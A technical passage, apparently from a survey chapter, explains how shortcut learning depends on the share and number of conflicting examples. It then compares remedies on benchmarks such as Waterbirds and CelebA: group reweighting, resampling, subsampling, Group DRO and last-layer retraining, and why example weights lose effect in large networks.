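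The share of conflicting examples also explains why ten images can install a shortcut when 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds don't reliably remove one. Each planted pattern appeared in only one class, so no image with a pattern conflicted with the shortcut. The obvious remedy is to add images of other classes with the same pattern, but we can't infer how many it would take from the number needed to install the shortcut. Two changes to the training procedure, penalising large weights and adding noise to the images, also weakened the shortcuts in Yang and colleagues' experiments, though neither removed them completely.

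### When the network learns the shortcut first

Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for which feature a network learns faster at the start of training. Suppose the label y and a shortcut attribute a are each +1 or −1, and a fraction α of the examples is aligned (a = y). Let $\beta_c$ be the strength of the core feature, which the intended solution uses, and $\beta_s$ the strength of the shortcut. A feature's strength is how much a training step on one example changes the output for other examples that have the same feature.

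At the start, an untrained network favours neither label on average, so every example pushes the output towards its own label with the same average force of ½. For the core feature, all these pushes agree, and the network learns it at a rate of $\beta_c/2$. For the shortcut, the aligned examples push one way and the conflicting ones push the other way. The net push is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, and the rate is $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)/2$. The network therefore learns the shortcut faster when

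$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

With the conflict share q = 1 − α, this becomes

$$q<\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\beta_c}{\beta_s}\right)$$

| Strength of the shortcut relative to the core feature | The shortcut leads when the conflict share is below |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4.5% |
| 1.5 times | 16.7% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 4 times | 37.5% |
| 10 times | 45% |

A shortcut that is no stronger than the core feature never leads. At a conflict share of 50%, no shortcut leads, however strong, because the pushes cancel out. In Waterbirds, where the conflict share is 5%, the background leads if it is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. This low threshold is consistent with the finding that the network learned the background first, but that finding doesn't test the formula, because nobody measured the two strengths independently.

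The derivation assumes an extremely wide network in which separate sets of weights process the core feature and the shortcut. In the simplest version, each of the two has the same strength in every example. A more general version lets these strengths vary between examples, and the network can then learn some conflicting examples early while its loss on others rises.

Fazla and Hashemi checked the condition on a linear model with two inputs and report that the behaviour changed at the threshold given by the formula. They used each input's size as its strength, but under the theorem's definition, strength in a linear model grows with the square of the input's size. An input twice as large is so four times as strong, which raises the threshold from 25% to 37.5%. Estimating β from how prominent a feature looks is therefore risky.

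The condition describes early training and does not establish what the network finally learns. While the shortcut dominates, the loss on conflicting examples rises above its starting value, but the theorem guarantees this only for some unspecified period. An approximation in the same paper implies that the rise starts to slow immediately. As the network fits the aligned examples, their gradients shrink and the conflicting examples contribute a larger share of the total. The network may then learn the core feature, or it may memorise the conflicting examples.

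Tu and colleagues observed a late recovery of this kind in BERT. Its overall accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about five passes through the data, but its accuracy on held-out conflicting examples rose until about the tenth. They measured 62.5% accuracy on HANS, compared with 53.8% for the same model in an earlier study that trained it for less time. Researchers who stop training when average accuracy levels off can therefore overestimate how many conflicting examples a network needs.

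### Whether the share or the number matters

The share and the number of conflicting examples both matter. The share determines how strongly these examples influence each weight update. In MultiNLI, where the share is 0.19%, only about one in 17 batches of 32 training pairs contains a clear conflict. The number determines how many variations of the intended pattern the network is trained on, and how many exceptions it has to memorise if it keeps the shortcut.

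The compression theory of Marty and colleagues, described earlier, gives a way to compare them. Suppose a shortcut is wrong on a fraction q of N examples, while the intended rule is always right. The best a learner can do with the shortcut is to trust it with a confidence of 1 − q, which costs this many extra bits:

$$N\cdot H(q),\quad H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Encoding the exceptions to the shortcut takes 469 bits when 100 of 1,000 examples conflict with it, and 4,690 bits when there is ten times as much data with the same 10% share. Diluting the original 100 conflicts among 100,000 examples raises the total from 469 to 1,141 bits, because rarer exceptions are more surprising. For an ideal learner, the number of conflicts therefore matters much more than their share. Real networks train for a limited number of steps and can get stuck with the rule they learned first, so dilution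 probably hurts them more than this calculation suggests.

The experiments can't settle the question, because most of them changed the share and the number together. Lovering and colleagues kept the size of the dataset roughly fixed while raising the conflict share, and Tu and colleagues reduced both by removing examples. Comparing different tasks shows only that neither figure is enough to predict the result:

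| Training data and model | Conflicting examples | Conflict share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions, BERT base | 247 | 0.07% | 36.1% on PAWS |
| Number sequences with the rule "contains a 1", recurrent network | 200 | 0.1% | no errors |
| MultiNLI, BERT base | 727 | 0.19% | 62.5% on HANS |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 240 | 5% | 60% to 80% in the worst group |

The share of conflicting examples also depends on the denominator. Lovering and colleagues cite a count by McCoy and colleagues in which about 10% of the MultiNLI pairs with lexical overlap were not entailments. The clear conflicts make up only 0.19% of the whole training set, because most pairs don't have this kind of overlap. When a cue is absent from most of the data, the share among the examples that contain it better indicates how well the shortcut predicts the label during training.

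### Why a threshold from one task does not apply to another

The number of conflicting examples needed depends on the two features, the model and the length of training, and any of these can change it by orders of magnitude. A small change in the images can be enough to shift this threshold. In an experiment in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), pretrained vision models relied more on an object's shape as the background texture faded. Later sections cover the different thresholds for reinforcement learning agents, networks trained on graph problems and fine-tuned chat models.

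For a new task, it is safer to measure how many conflicting examples are needed than to rely on a figure from another task. One way is to keep the amount of training data fixed, vary the share of conflicting examples (say, 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%), and plot accuracy on held-out conflicting examples. Each share needs several runs, since BERT's accuracy on HANS had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five random seeds. Training should continue until accuracy on the held-out examples stops rising.

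A second set of runs can help separate the effect of the share of conflicting examples from the effect of the number of distinct ones. These runs use the version with 0.1% conflicts, but repeat those examples until they make up 1% of the data. The results can then be compared with those from the version that has 1% distinct conflicts. If they are similar, giving more weight to the existing examples may be enough. If the distinct examples do much better, the dataset needs new ones.

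## Balancing the data when the shortcut is known and labelled

If every training example is labelled with both its class and its shortcut attribute, an engineer can count the examples in each combination of the two before training and decide how much influence each group should have. The simplest methods set that influence in advance by weighting, repeating or discarding examples. Group DRO is more elaborate and adjusts the weights during training. Another method takes less compute because it leaves the main training run unchanged and retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data.

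### Inverse-frequency weights

The usual weight is inversely proportional to the size of the group. For n training examples in G groups, with $n_g$ examples in group g, it is

$$w_g=\frac{n}{G\,n_g}$$

In Waterbirds, a landbird on land gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 3,498), or 0.34.

| Group | Examples | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
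| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 |

The weights in each group add up to about 1,199, a quarter of the total. Putting them into the weighted loss gives

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\sum_{i\in g}\frac{n}{G\,n_g}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group g. Training now minimises the plain average of the four group losses, so an improvement on the 56 waterbirds on land counts as much as an equal improvement on the 3,498 landbirds on land. Half of each class's weight lies on each background, so the background alone no longer predicts the label. The weights average to one over the dataset, which keeps the loss on its usual scale.

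### Why resampling can train more stably than weighting

To resample by group, the program picks one of the four groups with equal probability and then picks an example from that group. It draws with replacement because the small groups would otherwise run out.

Resampling gives the same average loss as inverse-frequency weights, but the individual batches are very different. With weights and ordinary sampling, about 69% of batches of 32 contain no waterbirds on land, and each one that does appear has a weight of 21.4. With resampling, a batch contains eight waterbirds on land on average, each with a weight of one.

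The difference in noise is easy to calculate. For one drawn example, let c be its weight if it belongs to group g and zero otherwise. Under both methods c averages 1/G, but its variance differs:

$$\text{weighting: } \frac{w_g}{G}-\frac{1}{G^2}\qquad\qquad \text{resampling: } \frac{1}{G}-\frac{1}{G^2}$$

For waterbirds on land, the noise is 5.29 with weighting and 0.19 with resampling, a factor of 28. Weighting is less noisy than resampling for landbirds on land, whose weight is below one, but the rare groups contribute most of the noise.

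Large weights can also make single steps overshoot. Near a minimum θ*, the loss on an example is roughly $\frac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, where h is the loss's curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η and weight w multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηwh. If ηwh exceeds 2, each step ends further from the minimum than it began. With a weight of 21.4, the highest safe learning rate is 21.4 times lower than with a weight of one. Resampling avoids this reduction because every example it draws has a weight of one.

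This advantage concerns only the noise and size of the steps, since resampling still repeats the same 56 images.

### Subsampling

Subsampling to equal groups avoids the repetition. The program chooses the subset at random once, before training, and keeps only a small part of most benchmarks:

| Dataset | Examples kept per group | Examples kept in total | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
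| Waterbirds | 56 | 224 | 4.7% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 5,548 | 3.4% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 9,126 | 4.4% |
| CivilComments | 12,731 | 50,924 | 18.9% |

Discarding over 95% of the data through group subsampling has practical advantages. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured about 5 minutes per pass for subsampling, compared with 33 for group resampling. Networks trained on the subsampled data were also less sensitive to how long they trained. On Waterbirds, the best resampling run stopped after 3 passes through the data and the best subsampling run after about 175.

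They also tested the methods without regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. With only a weak penalty on large weights and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 percentage points for resampling and 1.5 for subsampling across the four datasets. A later section explains why example weights can lose their effect in large networks.

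### Group DRO

Inverse-frequency weights depend only on group size, but a small group may be easy to learn and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) weights groups by their current loss instead. Sagawa and colleagues developed the version that most later work compares against. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q}\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

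On the right, q is a set of non-negative group weights that add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss.

Finding the worst group exactly would require a pass through all the data before every step. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the weights instead. Starting from equal weights, it repeats four steps:

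1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Compute the loss on this example and raise the group's weight accordingly: $q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y))$. The step size $\eta_q$ sets how quickly the weights respond.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the network in proportion to the group's weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$.

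Suppose that $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and that the loss stays at 2.0 on waterbirds on land and at 0.1 on each of the other three groups. After 20 draws from each group, waterbirds on land hold about 94% of the weight. The network then improves mostly on that group, so the group's loss falls and the weights stop shifting towards it.

An earlier version of the algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version shifts the weights gradually and adds less than 5% to the running time of standard training. They proved that for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the evidence for them is experimental.

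### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

Group DRO has little loss left to reduce once a network fits every training example, because even the largest group loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two ways of stopping the network from fitting the data perfectly. They first used a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss and so discourages large weights, raising λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. They also tried stopping training early, after one pass through the data for the image networks and three for BERT.

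The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with standard training first and Group DRO second.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regularisation, long training | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Regularisation alone made standard training worse on the two image datasets. A network that cannot fit everything lowers its average loss most by fitting the common groups, and on Waterbirds the strongly penalised network classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly, even in training. Group DRO prevents that trade-off, while regularisation keeps the training results close to the test results. Combining them reduced average accuracy by 1 to 3 points with early stopping.

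Some overfitting remained. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds network, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, and only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding a term that depends on group size:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\left[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

With C = 2, the value that worked best on the validation data, this adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The added term changes which group counts as the worst, so training continues on the small group after its loss has fallen below the others. Because the term is constant, it doesn't change any group's gradient. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large, and performance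 on the larger groups got worse.

Imperfect group labels can still help. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with lipstick-wearing, a related attribute, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the correct group labels and 37.8% for standard training. Wrong class labels are probably more harmful, because a mislabelled example keeps a high loss and draws weight towards its group.

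### Whether Group DRO does better than simple balancing

In theory, Group DRO can find solutions that no fixed weights would produce when the loss is non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, some choice of fixed weights always makes the Group DRO solution optimal. They also give a non-convex example with two data points where this fails. The best compromise has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a solution that does well on one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

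In experiments, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than the simple alternative, resampling by group. It reached 91.4% on Waterbirds against 88.0% for resampling, and 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA. The difference was much larger on MultiNLI, at 77.7% against 64.8%, and resampling did slightly worse there than standard training.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider search over settings such as learning rate and batch size. They tried 50 random combinations for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracy.

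| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Resampling by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The three methods that use group labels differ significantly only on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2%, while resampling and Group DRO both average 81.3%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe Group DRO without the adjustment for group size, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

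Standard training also scores much higher in this table, with 85.5% on Waterbirds compared with 63.7% in the earlier comparison. As a result, resampling improves on it by 2 points here and by 24 points in the earlier study. Much of a balancing method's apparent benefit can therefore depend on how thoroughly the researchers tuned the baseline.

A plausible explanation for the MultiNLI result is that equal groups give half of the training weight to pairs with a negation word in the second sentence. These are only about 7% of the training pairs, so the shortcut doesn't help with most of the data. Subsampling discards nearly all the pairs without negation, and resampling with early stopping has a similar effect. The best resampling run stopped after two passes. If each pass has as many draws as the training set has examples, the run had used about 64% of the largest group but had drawn each entailment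 pair with negation about 45 times. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that Group DRO works better here because it can penalise such a mild shortcut without removing the correlation entirely.

### Balancing only the classes

Class balancing needs no labels for the shortcut. In Waterbirds, it gives landbirds and waterbirds equal weight and ignores the background. Because groups are subdivisions of classes, this also changes the group proportions, but the change doesn't always help. In this dataset, 5% of each class appears on the wrong background, so the share of examples that conflict with the shortcut stays at 5% however one balances the classes.

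LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, showed that class balancing can lower worst-group accuracy. They fine-tuned pretrained networks without early stopping, until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. The larger class is about six times the size of the smaller one in CelebA and about eight times in CivilComments. On both datasets, whether they resampled or weighted by class, worst-group accuracy fell steeply during training to a level no better than without balancing.

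Subsampling by class worked well on CelebA, even though it produces the same proportions as resampling. Both methods raise blond men from 0.9% to about 2.9% of the effective training data. But resampling repeats each blond person 5.7 times as often as each person who isn't blond, and LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse under resampling to overfitting on the few blond men. Stopping training early, at a carefully chosen point, seemed to prevent the collapse.

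On Waterbirds, subsampling by class was the harmful method. It cuts the 3,682 landbirds to 1,113, the number of waterbirds, and leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. If the larger class contains a rare group, subsampling by class discards many of the examples that contradict the shortcut, so it helps to check where the rare groups are first. In CelebA, the only very small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues advise against subsampling by class altogether, partly because it scored 51.2% on CivilComments, 10 points below standard training.

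LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of subsampling and resampling. They first discard examples from the larger class until it reaches a chosen multiple of the smaller one, and then resample so that batches contain both classes equally. For Waterbirds with a ratio of 2:1, the steps are:

1. Keep all 1,113 waterbirds.
2. Keep 2,226 landbirds chosen at random, about 111 of which are on water.
3. Draw from the two classes with equal probability, so that each waterbird comes up twice as often as each landbird.

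On Waterbirds, a 2:1 mixture keeps twice as many landbirds on water as full subsampling. It also repeats waterbirds less than full resampling, which draws each one 3.3 times as often as each landbird. The mixture reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.9% for resampling alone. On CivilComments, a 3:1 mixture did best, with 77.6%. On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse in worst-group accuracy, but subsampling still did better, with 74.1%.

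The ratio can be tuned without group labels. On all three datasets, choosing it by worst-class accuracy gave the same ratio as choosing it by worst-group accuracy. The same procedure could mix subsampling and resampling of groups, but LaBonte and colleagues tested it only on classes.

### Retraining only the last layer

All the methods so far balance the data for the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced a cheaper method in 2022, deep feature reweighting (DFR). As Hill and colleagues describe it, the procedure is:

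1. Train the network in the standard way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and compute the internal representation v of each example in a held-out set with group labels.
3. Subsample the held-out set until all groups are the same size.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one on the balanced set B.

The new layer is a linear classifier with weights W and offsets b, which minimises

$$\min_{W,b}\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell(Wv_i+b,\;y_i)$$

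Since the representations no longer change, the program computes them once, and fitting the layer takes a fraction of the time of full training.

If the new layer classifies waterbirds on land correctly, the standard network must already have learned features of the bird, but its original last layer gave too much weight to the background. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may not have learned those features, or the held-out set may have been too small for the new layer to learn to use them.

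Hill and colleagues give further evidence that a network with poor worst-group accuracy can still have learned good features. When they trained a whole network on CelebA with class weights, its worst-group accuracy was very low, consistent with the collapse described above. Retraining its last layer on class-balanced held-out data raised that accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's.

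DFR's published results are close to those of Group DRO. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) list worst-group accuracies of 92.1% for DFR and 90.7% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, and 86.9% for DFR and 89.3% for Group DRO on CelebA. They copied these figures from earlier papers, so they aren't a new replication.

The Waterbirds comparison also gives DFR an advantage, because researchers usually retrain the last layer on half of the benchmark's validation set. That set contains 599 conflicting images, more than twice as many as the training set, because Sagawa and colleagues gave each class an equal number of land and water backgrounds there. DFR therefore trains on about 300 additional conflicting images, which the other methods use only to choose settings.

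### When retraining the last layer fails

Some earlier results suggested that last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out data is as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1.0, separately in the main training run and in the retraining. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and balanced the classes throughout. For a fair comparison, the standard networks also trained on the examples held out for retraining.

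Retraining helped significantly only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. A network retrained at a given ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as one trained at that ratio from the start, and the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. With no balancing and the usual group proportions in both stages, retraining did not help on any of the four benchmarks.

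Hill and colleagues found no strong sign on any of the datasets that standard training squeezes the representations of all training examples in a class together, even after training for three times as long as usual. This counts against the explanation they had expected, which was that held-out examples help because their representations are still spread out.

MultiNLI is again an exception: retraining made the networks less robust than standard training did, and worst-group accuracy fell as the held-out groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite other work that found the best mixture for MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share. Equal groups are a sensible starting point, but other proportions may work better when most examples don't contain the shortcut.

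The held-out set can also be too small. Setting aside 20% of the Waterbirds training data gives only about 11 waterbirds on land, so the balanced set has around 45 images. The last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 inputs, so it can easily fit chance patterns in 45 images. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced the resulting noise by averaging the weights of ten linear classifiers, each trained on a different balanced subset. LaBonte and colleagues point out that this works only for linear models, because averaging the weights of whole networks doesn't generally produce a working network.

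The choice of network to retrain also matters. Researchers often save several versions, or checkpoints, during training and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, argue that this can discard the best features, since a checkpoint may score badly only because of its last layer. They retrain the last layer of every saved checkpoint before comparing them. Their full method, which also changes how the features are trained, averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy, against 83.9% for the best competitor with the same access to group labels. The competitors' figures come from published papers with their own training set-ups, so the 3-point difference is weak evidence for the selection rule.

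Comparing checkpoints after retraining their last layers takes little compute, but it uses more of the group-labelled data. If the same images are used to fit and rank the last layers, layers that happen to fit those images will rank too high. It is safer to fit the layers on one part of the held-out data and rank them on another, if the smallest group has enough examples for both.

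## Why upweighting can lose its effect in large networks

Upweighting increases the penalty for mistakes on the chosen examples. A large network can eventually classify every training example correctly, which leaves no mistakes to penalise. This probably explains why, in the benchmark comparison described earlier, removing regularisation hurt resampling much more than subsampling.

### A worked example with two points

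Take a classifier with one input x and the score ax + b. It predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The training set has a negative point at x = −1 with weight w and a positive point at x = +1 with weight 1. The margin m of a point is its score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so a large margin means a confident correct answer. With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, the weighted total is

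$$L(a,b)=w\,e^{-(a-b)}+e^{-(a+b)}$$

For a fixed slope a, the best offset is b = −½ ln(w). The decision boundary, where the score is zero, then lies at

$$x=-\frac{b}{a}=\frac{\ln w}{2a}$$

Equal weights put the boundary at 0, halfway between the points. With w = 100 and a = 5, it lies at 0.46, much closer to the positive point. With a = 50, it lies at 0.046, so the weight has almost no effect.

Training keeps increasing the slope $a$ because the loss at the best $b$ is $2\sqrt{w}\,e^{-a}$, which keeps falling as $a$ grows and never reaches a minimum. The slope grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the effect of the weight fades gradually.

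Upweighting can lose its effect because multiplying the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ by a weight $w$ is the same as subtracting $\ln w$ from the margin $m$, since $w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$. A weight of 100 therefore subtracts 4.6, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 50. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, behaves almost identically to the exponential loss when margins are large. In Waterbirds, group balancing gives a waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is equivalent to subtracting only 4.1 from its margin.

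### The maximum-margin solution

With more inputs, the scores of a linear classifier also grow without limit if it can separate the classes, but the direction of its parameter vector θ settles. It approaches the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert=1}\;\min_i\; y_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i)$$

No example weights appear in this formula. Wang, Chatterji et al. (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument for why the weights disappear. Giving a point a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and identical copies don't change the widest gap between the classes. The same argument applies to resampling. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a formal account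 that also covers non-linear networks, provided they can separate the training data.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiment

Byrd and Lipton (2018) ran the first direct test on ordinary deep networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, using 17 ratios of class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. They repeated the training nine times at each ratio, with 1,000 passes through the data each time. They mainly measured the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

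Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. By the end, it had no clear relation to them for most ratios. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (The 82% compares majority votes over nine runs, which are steadier than single runs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

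The effect of the weights took a long time to disappear. When BERT was fine-tuned to recognise sentence pairs with the same meaning, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to stabilise under the more extreme weights. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so weights can still matter in ordinary use.

Byrd and Lipton also removed images from one class and reduced the weight of the other class to compensate. The networks still favoured the larger class, so the weights did not undo the effect of removing images.

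These experiments weighted whole classes and had no planted shortcut. They show that the effect of weights can fade, but not which rule the network follows afterwards. Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels to test whether the weights failed to matter only because a perfect rule for cats and dogs exists. The weights still had no meaningful effect.

### Weights that change during training

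Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that upweighting can also lose its effect in some settings with group DRO, even though group DRO raises a group's weight whenever its loss is high. Their result covers any method that assigns each example a weight at every step, provided the weights converge to positive values.

The proof is easiest to follow for linear regression with more parameters than examples:

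1. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters.
2. However the weights change, the parameters therefore stay within the set of points that such sums can reach from the starting point.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that set fits all the labels.
4. Every method whose training loss falls to zero must end at that point. The weights affect only the route.

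Zhai and colleagues showed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same values for the model's 784 parameters. They extended the proof to extremely wide networks trained with a squared loss.

The theory only partly describes real networks. In the experiments described earlier, after long training with the usual regularisation, Group DRO did no better than standard training on CelebA, as the theory suggests, but it still did much better on Waterbirds.

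### How memorised exceptions let the shortcut survive

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes, weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency. On CelebA, they widened a small ResNet by a factor of up to 96. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed network. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

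| Dataset | Best small model, weighted | Large models, weighted | Standard training, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% | below 50% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best | about 56% |

Only the large models fitted every training example. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets, so a developer looking only at the average would have chosen a large model. On Waterbirds, weighting outperformed standard training by about 17 points in the small model and by at most 2 in the large ones.

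Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the examples a model has to memorise. A model that fits all its training data must memorise every example that its general rule gets wrong, and training tends to favour the rule that leaves fewer to memorise. In Waterbirds, the background rule is wrong on 240 images. Suppose that a rule based on the bird is wrong on 10% of all images, perhaps because some birds are partly hidden. A model using the bird rule would then have to memorise about 480 images, so training would tend to favour the background rule. Upweighting the 240 images makes the model fit them sooner but doesn't change how many it has to memorise.

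To make this precise, they studied a linear model with an intended feature, a shortcut feature and a large number of noise columns. Each example's noise is nearly unique, so the model can use it to correct the score of one example without changing the others. Each correction lengthens the parameter vector, and the maximum-margin solution is the shortest vector that fits everything with a margin of at least one. With n examples, of which $n_c$ are conflicting, the squared lengths satisfy

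$$\lVert\theta_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2\le c_1+c_2\,n_c\qquad\qquad \lVert\theta_{\text{intended}}\rVert^2\ge c_3\,n$$

The first bound holds for at least one solution that ignores the intended feature, and the second holds for every solution that ignores the shortcut. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ don't depend on the number of examples, so training favors the shortcut when conflicting examples are rare enough. The formal theorem applies when at most 1 in 2,001 examples conflict with the shortcut, and it gives a lower bound of two thirds on the worst-group error.

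Simulations with a conflict share of 10% showed the same pattern, with a worst-group error of 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for large ones. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut feature with noise, a large model did best, which is good evidence that the shortcut caused the large models' higher error. But the explanation assumes that the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut, and they acknowledge that a model may learn a shortcut instead for other reasons, such as the shortcut being simpler.

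A network that has memorised the exceptions has little left to learn from them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proposes adjusting the network's scores during training according to predictions on held-out data, where memorisation cannot help.

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for the memorised examples inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They switched off the channels (groups of units that share a filter) with the largest gradients for each group. Switching off two channels changed training accuracy on a conflicting group by up to 12.0 points, whereas switching off three changed it by at most 2.2 points on the aligned groups. Accuracy on new images stayed relatively stable, which fits the idea that the channels stored particular training images. But the network classified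 only 48% of the training images of landbirds on water correctly, so the result doesn't show how a network stores exceptions once it has fitted them all. To address spurious correlations, *FairDropout* (2025) adapts a method that confines memorisation to particular neurons and was designed for mislabelled data.

### Early stopping and strong weight decay

Early stopping works because weights change what a network learns first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under standard training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it improved on all four together and separated them by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting evens out the speed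 of learning but leaves the final solution unchanged. The experiment tested rare classes, but a rare group may behave differently when a shortcut competes with the intended rule.

Weight decay, the ℓ2 penalty introduced earlier, limits the scores. In the two-point example, it would hold a at some finite value, so the boundary would stay away from zero. Byrd and Lipton found that an ℓ2 penalty restored part of the effect of the example weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and doesn't penalise large parameters, did not.

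The penalty has to be strong enough to prevent the network from fitting the training data closely. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network trained with a squared loss still reaches a training loss below ε despite the penalty, its outputs differ from those of standard training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, raising the penalty to 0.1 improved the large weighted models on both image datasets, but on CelebA a small model still did best.

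With both remedies, the effect of an example weight also depends on the stopping time or the penalty. A weight of 20 can have a large effect after 3 passes through the training data and almost none after 300, so it makes sense to tune the weight together with the stopping time or penalty, using worst-group accuracy on validation data.

### Subsampling

Subsampling changes which points the network has to fit, so its effect does not fade the way upweighting's can. In the Waterbirds illustration, the balanced set has 224 images. The background rule is wrong on 112 of them, while the intended rule, if it misreads 10%, is wrong on about 22 and so now requires less memorisation.

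Sagawa and colleagues trained a large model on subsampled CelebA data, and it reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the best small model trained with upweighting. Average accuracy was about 89% for both. Larger models did better on the subsampled data, and the strength of the ℓ2 penalty made little difference. The discarded data may matter more on tasks where the intended feature takes many examples to learn.

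### Losses with polynomial tails

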